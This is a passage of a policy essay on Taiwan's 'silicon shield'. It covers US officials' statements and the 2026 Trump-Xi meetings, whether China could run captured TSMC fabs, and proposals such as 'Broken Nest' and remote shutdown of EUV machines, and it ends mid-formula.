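In the strategy's passage on the Middle East, the White House names keeping Gulf energy supplies out of an enemy's hands as one of America's permanent "core interests", but expects America's historic reason for focusing on the region to "recede" as the United States produces more of its own energy. If officials came to think about chips in the same way, American fabs would slowly weaken the case for defending Taiwan.

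The Pentagon's National Defense Strategy followed on January 23, 2026. It does not directly mention Taiwan, according to CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration’s New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* (2026). The Pentagon promised "a strong denial defense" along the First Island Chain (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026) and said it would make clear that any aggression against American interests would fail. Bonny Lin and Brian Hart of CSIS think this covers the Taiwan Strait, and that the Pentagon kept its language on China mild to leave Trump more options in his dealings with Xi.

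Bessent has used the most alarming language about chips. Hürriyet Daily News reported that in the Davos speech where he gave the 97 percent figure, he called Taiwan's share "the single biggest threat to the world economy" and said that a blockade, or the destruction of the island's fabs, would be an "economic apocalypse". In a television interview covered by Taiwan News, he put the share at 99 percent and compared the danger to the Arab oil embargo of 1973. Both times he proposed reducing the dependence, in Davos by moving chip production to the United States.

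Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, came closest to promising that the United States would fight. In 2025, at the Shangri-La Dialogue, a yearly defense conference in Singapore, he said that China would not invade Taiwan while Trump was president, and that if deterrence failed, his department would "fight and win—decisively". Dobell took this as the end of strategic ambiguity. A year later, Dobell heard Hegseth speak at the same conference without mentioning Taiwan. When asked about a $14 billion arms sale to the island, Hegseth said only that the decision was the president's.

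### The three Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. AI and Taiwan were both active issues between them, but the public accounts of the meetings do not link American chip supplies to a promise to defend the island.

In Beijing, Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries and warned that mishandling it could lead to "clashes and even conflicts", according to Chinese state media quoted in *Beyond Taiwan, a ‘Decent Peace’ at the Trump-Xi Summit* (Froman, 2026). The White House account of the closed-door talks did not mention Taiwan directly (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On the flight home, Trump said he had "made no commitment either way" and that the last thing the country needed was "a war that's 9,500 miles away".

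Trump made a similar remark to Fox News, saying he was "not looking to have somebody go independent" and then have to cross the ocean to fight. This warns Taiwan against declaring independence but leaves open what he would do if China attacked without provocation. *‘May do it. May not do it’* (Shi, 2026) therefore goes too far in treating the remark as a declaration that the United States would not fight over Taiwan. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said during the same trip that American policy was "unchanged" and that taking Taiwan by force would be "a terrible mistake".

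Trump told Fox News that he was holding a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan "in abeyance" and that his approval depended on China. Fortune's *Trump thinks Taiwan is a 'very good negotiating chip' with China* (2026) quotes him as saying, "It's a very good negotiating chip for us, frankly." A separate $11 billion package, which his administration had authorized in December 2025, had not moved forward either. Some analysts thought that merely discussing the sales with Xi might violate the Six Assurances, nonbinding principles from 1982. One of these is that Washington had not agreed to consult Beijing on arms sales to Taiwan.

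In the interview, Trump also said he would like everybody making chips in Taiwan to come to America, and he repeated his old accusation that the island had stolen the industry. Shortly after the two leaders' talks, Washington cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 AI chips to about ten large Chinese companies, according to a Reuters report that Froman cites.

At the White House on September 24, Xi pressed Trump to oppose Taiwanese independence, according to Chinese state media. The $14 billion arms package was still on hold. David Perdue, the American ambassador to China, said Trump had defended the sales to Xi as ordinary business and had even asked him "would he like to buy some" (Finley, *White House jokes that Trump could sell weapons to China and Taiwan*, 2026). The leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). ChinaFile's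 *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) listed Taiwan among the unresolved issues.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. In his opening remarks, Trump spoke about oil shipments, Iran, trade and American farmers, and told Xi that as long as they were both in charge "we are never going to have a problem". Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that new American restrictions on advanced AI chips had caused friction before the meeting, and that the dispute was still open afterward.

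None of these officials gave chips as a reason to send American troops. When Bessent and Trump talked about the dependence, they talked about ending it. President Biden said repeatedly that the United States would defend Taiwan. Trump avoids saying so, even though American AI companies need the island far more in 2026 than they did in 2022. The two men differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence of how chips affect American willingness to fight. But growing dependence has not been enough to produce a firmer public commitment. Beijing may pay more attention to where American ships and missiles are than to what presidents say.

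### Hsiao's argument about AI

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (September 18, 2026), Sherry Hsiao thinks the AI race is changing Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. Beijing wanted Taiwan long before large language models existed, and Xi has tied his legacy to bringing the island under Communist rule. That goal has little to do with Taiwan's economic value. Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having their advanced chips made at TSMC and other foreign foundries. Hsiao argues that if Xi wanted Taiwan for its fabs, he would have no reason to wean China's AI industry off them.

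American companies are relying more on Taiwan. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin platform uses 150 suppliers there, AMD's competing Helios system depends on several Taiwanese firms, and OpenAI chose TSMC to make its first in-house AI chip, Jalapeño. The American lead over China in AI is generally thought to be a matter of months, and Hsiao doubts that factories in the United States will make a meaningful difference before the race reaches a decisive stage.

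David Feith, who handled technology and national security at the US National Security Council, agrees about the timing. He expects American leadership in AI to rely on Taiwan for many years, according to *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* (Fan, 2026). TSMC produced its first wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona in October 2025, and some people concluded that the United States would no longer need Taiwan within 18 months. Feith told a forum in Taipei that this was wrong, pointing to the packaging still done in Taiwan.

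Hsiao makes a good case that the American stake in Taiwan has grown. Critics of the shield often say that China cares far more about Taiwan than the United States does, and AI narrows that gap somewhat. But a larger stake does not settle what Washington would do. Hsiao herself recommends diplomacy, with American officials using the dependence to make a business case for stability in the strait, both at home and with Beijing. The Stimson Center says only that cooperation on AI "could" reinforce the shield by deepening American interest in Taiwan's security. It points to a joint statement in January 2026 backing Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that want to secure the AI supply chain. That group is far from a defense treaty, and Taiwan endorsed its principles without joining it.

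### The case against fighting for chips

McCallion, writing for Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favors military restraint, mainly argues that a disruption of chip supplies can't be too costly to bear if the war meant to prevent it would cost far more. The industry study he cites estimated that losing Taiwan's foundries for a year would cost the world's electronics makers $490 billion in revenue. Researchers at RAND, another think tank, estimated in 2016 that a year of severe war with China would shrink the American economy by 5 to 10 percent. Even the low end is well over $1 trillion, not counting the dead or the risk of nuclear war.

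The newer Bloomberg figures support his ranking, though by a smaller margin, with a war costing the United States about twice as much of its GDP as a blockade. His numbers for chips also look dated. He published on October 5, 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT was released, and was mostly considering phones, laptops and fighter jets. A year without new AI accelerators would hurt much more in 2026. But that loss alone would have to be enormous to justify a war between nuclear powers, and the war would stop the supply of accelerators anyway.

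People who want to deter China can answer that they hope never to fight, since a threat that works would prevent both a war and a chip shortage. McCallion replies that making such a threat also means deciding when one would rather fight than give way, and that Beijing can judge for itself whether fighting would make sense for the United States. A threat to fight a ruinous war for chips that the war would destroy is hard to believe. It is more believable if Washington has other reasons to fight, such as keeping the trust of Japan and other allies, or Taiwan's geography, which the White House put first. So his argument works well against treating chips as the sole reason for defending Taiwan, but less well against treating them as one reason among several.

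He also doubts that the United States would win. He quotes David Ochmanek, a RAND analyst, who said in 2019 that American forces usually failed to stop the aggression in war games. More recent evidence weakens this argument. CSIS ran a war game of a Chinese invasion 24 times and published the results in January 2023. In most of the scenarios, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the landing but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft.

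McCallion also worries that building up American forces could bring on the war. New ships and missiles take years to arrive. If Chinese leaders see them coming, they may decide that their chances will only get worse and attack early. In the inequality, a future buildup lowers *W*, the value of waiting, before it lowers *p*. The danger is real, but if Chinese leaders doubt that they could win now, the prospect of worse chances later does not make an early attack attractive.

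He recommends that Washington buy time by easing tensions with Beijing, keeping strategic ambiguity and helping allies make more chips. He regards a secure chip supply as a matter for economic policy, "largely irrelevant" to whether the United States should defend Taiwan.

Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, reaches a similar conclusion in the middle of the AI boom. He objects to risking war with "a highly motivated nuclear China in its own backyard" over interests that matter little to most Americans. He welcomes TSMC's plan to spend $250 billion on ten plants in the United States, but fears the investment may come to look like "a large bribe" to secure American protection. The usual worry in Taiwan is the opposite, that fabs in Arizona will make the island dispensable, and it seems better founded. A working fab in Arizona gives Americans less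 reason to fight over Taiwan, unless the fab still depends on the island. AI chips made in Arizona do depend on Taiwan for now, so Goldstein may be right for some years.

The shield may also have made Taiwan weaker. McCallion thinks faith in it has probably contributed to the island's low defense spending, and Feith said in Taipei that spending was still too low given Taiwan's wealth and the danger it faced. If people in Taiwan rely on American dependence instead of missiles and drones, *p* rises whether or not the United States intervenes.

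### Giving way to keep the chips flowing

Dependence could also make the United States less willing to confront China. Bessent's comparison with the Arab oil embargo is useful here because several countries that needed the oil changed their policies in response. Japan imported almost all its oil. In November 1973, despite its alliance with the United States, it publicly called on Israel to withdraw from the territories occupied in 1967, and Arab producers soon spared Japan further cuts.

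A Chinese quarantine of Taiwan could put Washington in a similar position. Beijing might let chip exports through as long as the United States withheld arms or stayed out of the dispute. An American president would then have to choose between a confrontation that would stop the chips and a concession that might keep them coming. The more AI companies and the stock market depended on the next shipment, the more tempting the concession would be. In that case, dependence on chips would lower *q* and make an attack more likely to succeed.

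Trump's handling of the $14 billion package shows that an American president can treat support for Taiwan as something to trade. William Yang, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, told the Associated Press that this might play into one of Taiwan's "nightmare scenarios", in which others bargain over the island without it. But there is no sign that Trump made the offer to protect the chip supply. He did not say what he wanted in return, but he had been urging China to import more from the United States and to put pressure on Iran, according to Fortune.

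A president who cared mainly about chips would have reason to make small concessions to China, such as delaying an arms sale to Taiwan, but not to accept Chinese control of the island. A delay would do the United States little harm and might keep the chips coming for another year. Chinese control would leave American AI companies dependent on Beijing for their most important component, if the fabs still worked. But a series of small concessions could leave Taiwan too weakly armed to hold out when the United States had to decide whether to accept Chinese control.

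## Whether China could capture and run TSMC's factories

American officials have worried for years that China might want to capture TSMC's fabs. In 2021 Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, said that if China absorbed Taiwan, the United States could go "from two generations ahead to maybe two generations behind", as quoted in McCallion's paper for Defense Priorities. A Chinese economist, Chen Wenling, has since called for seizing TSMC. The fabs' value to China, *K* in the inequality, depends on what would still work after the fighting and how long China could keep it running without foreign help.

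### A seized fab, from the first day

TSMC has said little about its plans for a war and declined to discuss them with Fortune (2023). The times in the table are therefore rough estimates, which assume that the fab survives the fighting intact and that the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and other suppliers cut it off completely.

| What the fab needs | Who supplies it | How long the fab might last without it | China's substitute in 2026 |
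|---|---|---|---|
| Power and water | Taiwan's grid and reservoirs, with imported fuel | Minutes to hours | Good: China could repair the grid and ship in fuel |
| Engineers | TSMC, plus resident staff from ASML and other toolmakers | Days to weeks | Many with 7 nm experience, few with EUV experience |
| Photoresists and other special chemicals | Mostly Japanese companies | Weeks to months | Very weak |
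| Blank wafers | Japan, Taiwan, Germany, South Korea | Months | Partial |
| Spare parts and service | ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA | Weeks for the first breakdowns, perhaps a year if crews strip some machines to repair others | Growing for etching and deposition, none for EUV |
| Design software and masks | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens; Japanese blanks for TSMC's own masks | Months, for designs already in production | Partial |
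| Memory for AI accelerators | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Weeks | Too little, and of lower quality |

TSMC's main fabs are on Taiwan's west coast, facing China. They use roughly a tenth of the island's electricity, and even a short power cut does lasting harm. Pumps and air filters stop, dust settles, and partly processed wafers have to be scrapped. In June 2019, a 13-minute power cut at a memory plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, disrupted production for about a month. Samsung had some warning before its fab in Austin, Texas, lost power in February 2021, but still needed more than a month to return to normal.

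Fabs can also recover quickly. In April 2024, TSMC had over 70 percent of its machines running again within ten hours of Taiwan's strongest earthquake in 25 years. But TSMC had its staff, suppliers and spare parts in place, and an occupying army couldn't count on having any of them.

Some of TSMC's engineers would flee, though a war might leave them few ways off the island. Those who stayed might not be much use. Collins and Erickson (2023), in *Silicon Hegemon*, point out that threats work better for stopping people than for making them do a difficult job well. They expect that some workers might refuse to serve a Chinese owner or quietly sabotage equipment, and that even a small loss of care could ruin output. The suppliers' staff would be missing too. ASML keeps teams of its own engineers next to TSMC's fabs, as Eric Breckenfeld explained in ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*

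Next the fab would run short of chemicals. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the circuit pattern, spoils within months, so a large stockpile is of limited help. It also has to be extremely pure. In early 2019 a single bad batch cost TSMC about $550 million in revenue. According to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, Chinese companies supply under 1 percent of China's photoresist even for older lithography machines, and have barely begun work on the kind needed for EUV.

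Inferior chemicals would hurt AI chips first. In the simplest model of chipmaking, the share of chips that work is

**e<sup>−*d* × *A*</sup>**

where *d* is the number of defects per square centimeter and *A* is the area of the chip. Suppose *d* rises from 0.1 to 0.3. For a phone processor of 1 square centimeter, the share of good chips falls from 90 to 74 percent. For an AI processor of 8 square centimeters, it falls from 45 to 9 percent. Real losses would be smaller, because manufacturers can switch off the faulty parts of a large chip and sell the rest, but a struggling fab could go on making phone chips long after it had stopped making useful numbers of AI accelerators.

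The EUV machines would also wear out. Each one produces light by firing lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, and the tin gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light. The mirrors come from the German company Zeiss and take months to make. TSMC owns more EUV machines than any other company, so crews could keep some going by stripping others for parts, but the number in service would shrink steadily.

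The occupiers would find masks, the plates that carry a chip's pattern, for products TSMC was making for Nvidia and Apple. They could print those chips while materials lasted, although AI accelerators would also need memory from South Korea or the United States. Huawei and other Chinese companies would have to redesign their own chips for TSMC's processes, which usually takes a year or more. A wafer spends around three months in a leading-edge fab, so most chips finished in the first three months would be ones TSMC had started before the war.

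### The hollow prize

McCallion concludes that the fabs would be "a hollow prize", citing an industry report that counted at least 50 bottlenecks in the chip supply chain, most of them in the United States or allied countries. Most analysts who have studied the question share his conclusion. Taiwan's National Security Bureau took the same view in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware, and so did Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, who said nobody could control the company by force. David Sacks, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*, adds that Washington could stop the fabs by barring American companies from supporting them.

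No one has ever captured a leading-edge fab, but a new Chinese fab did suddenly lose its suppliers in October 2018, when the United States cut off Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed memory maker, over the alleged theft of trade secrets. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers almost at once. Jinhua had a new plant that had cost billions of dollars, a willing workforce, no war damage and far simpler technology than TSMC's, yet within about five months it was preparing to halt production.

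Pham and Scholten base their "silicon testudo", the supply-chain version of the shield, on this dependence on foreign suppliers. The dependence is a good argument against invading to capture the factories, but it also means that Taiwan's protection depends partly on the Dutch, Japanese and American governments, which would have to enforce an embargo while their own economies were badly short of chips.

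Collins and Erickson describe a scenario in which China gains control of TSMC without landing troops. It disrupts shipping around Taiwan for months with military exercises, then offers to buy 51 percent of TSMC and to let traffic through once the deal closes. The fabs would be undamaged and the engineers still at work. Washington could try to block new tools for a Chinese-owned TSMC, but its allies and many American companies might refuse to go along because they needed the chips. Collins and Erickson consider the whole scenario unlikely. Still, the argument that China would gain little by taking TSMC depends on a political decision to impose an embargo as well as on engineering. An embargo would be much easier to agree on after an invasion, with the fabs damaged and the allies probably at war or close to it.

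### McKinney's reply

Jared McKinney, who teaches at the US Air War College, accepts that China would struggle at first. But in McKinney (2024), *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, he argues that Chinese engineers would "with time" reach a "good enough" solution, as they did "to the surprise of many" with deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the generation before EUV. An embargo would therefore not guarantee a long-run loss for Beijing. He thinks assurances that China could not run the fabs "functioned almost as invitations to take TSMC".

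The surprise that McKinney has in mind came from SMIC. DUV light has a wavelength of 193 nm, against 13.5 nm for EUV, and is too coarse to print the finest patterns in one exposure. SMIC prints them in several, a technique called multipatterning. Each exposure has to line up almost perfectly with the last, and each one adds cost and more chances for defects. SMIC began shipping 7 nm chips this way about four years ago, and its engineers have kept improving the process. Its third version, N+3, goes into the Kirin 9030, a phone processor that Huawei launched in late 2025. It packs in transistors as densely as TSMC's 6 nm process, according to STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*

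This is impressive engineering, but SMIC is still far behind. James (2026) reports in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* that the Kirin performs like a flagship phone chip of three years ago and that N+3 is 38 percent less dense than Intel's newest process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) classes the process as an advanced form of 7 nm that falls short of true 5 nm. AI Futures Project reports that SMIC has apparently not reached a workable yield at 5 nm. TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018 and now makes chips at 2 nm.

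For AI chips the evidence is weaker still. Many of the processor dies in Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, reportedly came from TSMC. Its successor depends much more on SMIC, and has smaller dies of about 400 square millimeters, down from about 665. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank them to improve yield. At 0.3 defects per square centimeter, the formula above predicts that 14 percent of the larger dies would work, compared with 30 percent of the smaller ones. SMIC is selling more chips, and its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*). But CEIAS, a Central European think tank, judged in July that China still could not make logic or memory chips at the quality and volume it needs.

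SMIC also did all this on foreign machines. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7 nm chips to DUV machines that it had stockpiled from ASML before export restrictions took effect. This partly supports McKinney, because the occupiers of a TSMC fab would also have to get foreign machines to do more than their makers intended. But SMIC never faced anything like a wartime embargo. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that Chinese companies were still buying advanced models aggressively. Washington has debated a ban on servicing these machines. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James 2026) reports that the ban would affect the ones that make China's most advanced chips, which suggests that SMIC still needs that servicing.

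YMTC, a Chinese maker of flash memory, is a better test. About half its fab equipment came from American suppliers before the United States cut off those sales in 2022. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) describes YMTC as moving toward fabs built mostly with Chinese tools. So a Chinese chipmaker can survive the loss of a major supplier and replace much of what it lost in about four years. However, YMTC lost only its American suppliers, and flash memory depends much less on the finest lithography than TSMC's most advanced chips do. Jinhua's collapse and YMTC's recovery suggest that McKinney is right about the direction and that his critics are right about the first year or two. Developing Chinese replacements for EUV parts would probably take much longer.

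### China's own lithography machines

If China could build EUV machines, it could also repair captured ones, so its own EUV program is a rough guide to how long "with time" might be. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that former ASML engineers at a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype, partly from components salvaged from old ASML machines. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic and that the optics were the hardest part to reproduce.

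In October 2026 a separate Chinese effort, by the startup Langdao Silex, produced an EUV light source that the company said used 90 percent Chinese components. Its output was 15 watts, while the sources in ASML's production machines deliver hundreds. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put it three to five years from mass production. Experts interviewed by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, said China had announced an older type of lithography machine a few years ago, but he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

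In June 2026, AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used ASML's history to estimate when China could mass-produce 5 nm chips with its own EUV machines. The industry took 23 years to get from the first commercial EUV consortium, in 1997, to mass production of 5 nm chips in 2020. Adding 23 years to the start of China's program, which could be either 2015 or 2021, gives 2038 or 2044. A second method matches the Shenzhen prototype to the test machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, which gives 2037 to 2039. The same methods give the mid-2030s for Chinese DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips on a large scale.

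The forecasters treat these dates as a starting point. China knows which approaches worked for ASML, has more state money, and can use AI to speed up research, though they find AI's effect hard to estimate. More recent events also point to somewhat earlier dates for DUV. Reuters reported in July that China had begun mass-producing its own immersion DUV machines, which place a layer of water above the wafer to sharpen the image. China plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML makes 130 a year. But no one has shown that the Chinese machines can make 7 nm chips in volume.

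### Output, machines and people

If China captured TSMC, it could gain chips from the running fabs, machines to study and the people who know how to use them.

The chips would be worth most in the first weeks, when China would have the finished stock in TSMC's warehouses and whatever it could complete from wafers already in process. After a year under embargo, the leading-edge lines would probably be idle. After ten years some output might have returned, most likely in TSMC's older fabs. These use immersion DUV machines, which SMIC's engineers know well and China badly needs. A hundred seized machines would equal five years of Chinese production at the rate planned for 2027. The machines would need spare parts, but China will probably be able to make those long before it can make parts for EUV machines. The "good enough" result that McKinney expects might therefore be a large increase in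 China's 7 nm capacity rather than a working 2 nm line, though that would still give China many more AI chips.

Studying captured EUV machines would bring China almost nothing in the first year but could be very valuable by the tenth. No customer in China has ever bought one. At a project in Shenzhen, about 100 recent graduates take lithography components apart and put them back together while cameras film their desks. Dozens of complete machines would be a huge advance for them. Copying captured equipment has worked before. After three American B-29 bombers landed in the Soviet Union in 1944, Soviet engineers took one apart and had a copy flying by 1947. An EUV machine is harder to copy, because a finished mirror reveals little about how Zeiss polished it. Captured machines would also become less valuable if China waits. If the Shenzhen project succeeds around 2030, China would have much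 less to learn from them. If AI Futures Project's later dates are more accurate, machines captured well into the 2030s could still save China years of work.

TSMC's engineers may be the most valuable thing China could capture. In a 2021 survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited by AI Futures Project, seven industry experts rated skilled people about as important to China's toolmakers as three other factors combined: investment, blueprints and machines to inspect. In the first year after an invasion, nothing at TSMC would run without its engineers, and fewer of them would cooperate then than later. Over ten years, more might cooperate for money or under pressure, and they could train others. But their knowledge would slowly go out of date once they no longer worked with ASML and Nvidia on each new node.

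The best argument for a capture motive is that China could slowly gain from TSMC's machines and people. But those gains would come years after the war, and only if China won, while the economic loss, *L*, would start at once. China's own chipmakers would also lose their foreign supplies, as Courtney Donovan Smith, a columnist for Taiwan News, pointed out in 2022. He thought this might hurt China even more than losing Taiwan's chips.

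China can also get some of the same knowledge without a war. SMIC's co-chief executive, Liang Mong Song, worked at TSMC and then Samsung before joining, and he brought engineers with him. Since 2019 Beijing has offered chip experts abroad signing bonuses that start at $420,000 to $700,000. An invasion would mainly add engineers who had already turned down such offers, and they are the least likely to work well under occupation.

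## Proposals to destroy or disable the factories

Several Americans have proposed destroying or disabling TSMC's fabs if China invades, so that China would gain nothing by capturing the company. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), published in the US Army War College's journal, made the idea widely known. It was the college's most downloaded paper of the year, according to Data Center Dynamics. Jared McKinney is the scholar who doubts that the fabs would be a "hollow prize", and Peter Harris is a political scientist at Colorado State University. Their title comes from a Chinese proverb that asks how any egg can stay whole beneath a broken nest.

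### The "Broken Nest" plan

Deterrence by denial means persuading an attacker that it would fail, and deterrence by punishment means persuading it that even victory would do it too much harm. McKinney and Harris think denial no longer works for Taiwan, because China could probably conquer the island even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with navy connections told them that China aimed to complete a successful invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. This is one anonymous remark, and the International Institute for Strategic Studies thinks China would aim for three days. In the CSIS war game of 2023, the landing usually failed, which also counts against their premise.

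They also think that waiting is becoming more costly for China. People in Taiwan feel less and less Chinese, and Beijing may conclude that peaceful unification will never happen. In the inequality, this means that *W* is falling. Since an American threat to fight is dangerous and, in their view, hard to believe, they looked for punishments that need no American force. Their plan has several parts:

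- Taiwan buys mobile anti-ship missiles, rocket launchers and sea mines, and prepares its people for civil disobedience and guerrilla war after a defeat.
- Taiwan and the United States plan the destruction of TSMC's fabs. Taiwan also announces that it would fire missiles at chip plants in China, including SMIC's in Shanghai.
- The United States and its allies prepare to evacuate TSMC's engineers and give them refuge.
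- Washington organizes sanctions in advance, including a halt to chip exports to China that South Korea would join.
- Washington signals that after an invasion it would let Japan, South Korea and Australia build nuclear weapons.
- The United States assures Beijing that it does not support Taiwanese independence. Once the other measures are in place, it could also give up some vulnerable bases in Japan.

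McKinney and Harris concede that none of these punishments would be enough alone. They expect the loss of TSMC to paralyze China's high-tech industry during a war and hurt its economy for years afterward. In 2020, only 6 percent of the chips used in China came from Chinese factories.

Taiwan would destroy the factories itself. The plan depends on the United States doing nothing that China would regard as an act of war, since China might otherwise strike American forces first. To make the threat believable, Taiwan's leaders would announce that they would never let China capture the industry, and an automatic mechanism might destroy it once an invasion was confirmed. McKinney and Harris admit that convincing Beijing of the threat would be a major challenge, but think it might be easier than convincing Beijing that the United States would risk a great-power war.

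The precedent for these proposals is Sweden, which threatened during the Second World War to wreck its iron mines if Germany invaded. Germany never invaded, but Sweden also kept selling it ore for most of the war, so Hitler had little need to take the mines. Taiwan can't offer China the same bargain while export controls keep many Chinese companies from buying TSMC's best chips.

McKinney later wrote that part of the idea came from Liu Cixin's *Three-Body Problem* novels. In them, humanity holds off an alien invasion by threatening to broadcast the location of both planets, which would doom both. The threat eventually fails when control of the transmitter passes to a woman the aliens expect not to use it. They attack almost at once, and she doesn't use it.

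### O'Brien, Moulton and Colby

Three American politicians and officials have since put forward versions of the idea, and all of them give the United States a larger part.

| | Who would act | When | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinney and Harris, 2021 | Taiwan, with American help in planning | Once an invasion is confirmed | Deter an invasion |
| Robert O'Brien, 2023 | The United States and its allies | If they fail to stop the invasion | Keep the fabs from China |
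| Seth Moulton, 2023 | The United States | After China invades | Deter an invasion |
| Elbridge Colby, 2023–24 | Taiwan, or others if it refuses | If China is taking over the island | Both |

O'Brien, who was national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the news site Semafor that the United States would never let China take over the fabs. Sims reports in *Former Trump official claims the US would destroy TSMC plants* that O'Brien feared control of TSMC would make China the OPEC of silicon chips. O'Brien did not describe a specific plan, and he doubted that the fabs would survive an invasion anyway. He compared destroying them to Britain's attack on the French fleet after France surrendered to Germany in 1940.

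Moulton, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, raised the idea in May 2023 at a conference of the Milken Institute, a California think tank. Asked how American chip policy could deter China, he spoke of making clear to Beijing that the United States would "blow up" TSMC if China invaded, according to Taiwan News' *Defense minister says Taiwan will not let US 'blow up TSMC'* (2023). He said during the discussion that he was describing an idea under debate in Washington, not promoting it.

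Colby did promote it. That month he wrote on Twitter that it would be "insane to let TSMC fall into China's hands untouched". When people answered that this was for Taiwan to decide, he replied, "Sorry but that's not just a Taiwanese decision." In 2024 he called disabling or destroying TSMC "table stakes if China is taking over Taiwan", as Data Center Dynamics reported. He also argued that if Taiwan was unwilling to destroy TSMC, China would see a lack of resolve and be more likely to invade, according to Asia Business Daily's *'TSMC Chotohwa Strategy' Growing Geopolitical Risks Amid US-China Conflict*.

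Colby wrote all this as a private citizen. Since 2025 he has been the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, and he has spoken far more cautiously. At his confirmation hearing that March, he said Taiwan's fall would be "a disaster for American interests" and urged the island to spend closer to 10 percent of its GDP on defense (Taipei Times). A year later he told senators that the American military was concentrating on denial along the First Island Chain (Taipei Times). The next day, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With Elbridge Colby*, he said the Pentagon was "certainly not trying to change our traditional policy" on sensitive issues such as Taiwan and tried to be "calibrated and careful about what we say". In August 2026, when asked about Taiwan's annual military exercise, he said "you have to be strong" to prevent a war (TaiwanPlus, *Top Pentagon Advisor Backs Stronger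 Deterrence To Maintain Peace in Asia*).

He does not appear to have repeated the TSMC proposal in public since taking office, though he may not have dropped it. His posts were about what to do if China was winning, whereas his job is to prevent that. But Beijing has heard no such threat from the American government, only from people who were out of office or, in Moulton's case, in Congress.

### Remote shutdown and evacuation

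In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could disable TSMC's EUV machines remotely if China invaded. According to McKinney, the Dutch government had rehearsed doing so, and Taiwan's new technology minister implied that the command could go over the internet. McKinney prefers this "soft kill" in some ways to his original proposal, because it could stop all the machines at nearly the same moment with less risk of an accident. He also thinks Dutch involvement makes the threat more credible, because the Dutch would not be under fire or wrecking their own country's main industry.

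A shutdown that ASML could later reverse would also be easier for Taiwan to order, and therefore a more believable threat, because the fabs could restart if the invasion failed. But Chinese engineers could study the switched-off machines and perhaps revive them after some years, so China would lose less in the long run than if the damage were harder to undo. The reported switch also covers only EUV machines, so it would not stop the older DUV fabs that China would have the best chance of running.

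The weakest part of the scheme may be getting a remote command to the island. Taiwan's internet traffic runs through 15 undersea cables, and Chinese ships have already cut the two that serve Matsu, a group of Taiwanese islands near the Chinese coast. China would probably cut many more before an invasion and attack Taiwan's networks at the same time. Satellites could provide a backup, but in late 2024 McKinney judged that the service Taiwan was acquiring was too easy to jam. If China believed it could isolate the island first, the switch would do little to deter it.

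Evacuation would deprive China of TSMC's engineers, who may be worth more to it than the machines. McKinney and Harris wanted contingency plans to get them out quickly. Yadav and Reason, in a study for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, consider an evacuation unlikely. Its organizers would have to know which people were irreplaceable, and those people would have to be willing to return if needed. Flying engineers out before an attack would stop the fabs and make everyone else think the government expected to lose, and the alarm might prove false. If the government waited until missiles were hitting the airports, most of the engineers could not get out. Many would also refuse to leave without their families, so the flights would need many more seats. Sims estimates that an evacuation would cost the world economy over $1 trillion, but most of that would come from losing TSMC's chips, which an invasion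 would probably stop anyway.

A more modest version seems feasible. American and allied governments could promise visas and jobs to any TSMC engineer who got out of Taiwan. This would cost little, and nobody would have to decide when to act.

### Would Taiwan destroy its own fabs?

Taiwan would have to decide whether to carry out the threat after the threat had already failed to prevent an attack. Let *r* be the chance that Taiwan survives the invasion as a self-governing country. Let *F* be the value of working fabs to a Taiwan that survives, and *N* the value to Taiwan's leaders of keeping them from China if the island falls, minus the jobs and income that people living under occupation would lose. Destroying the fabs makes sense for those leaders only if

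**(1 − *r*) × *N* > *r* × *F***

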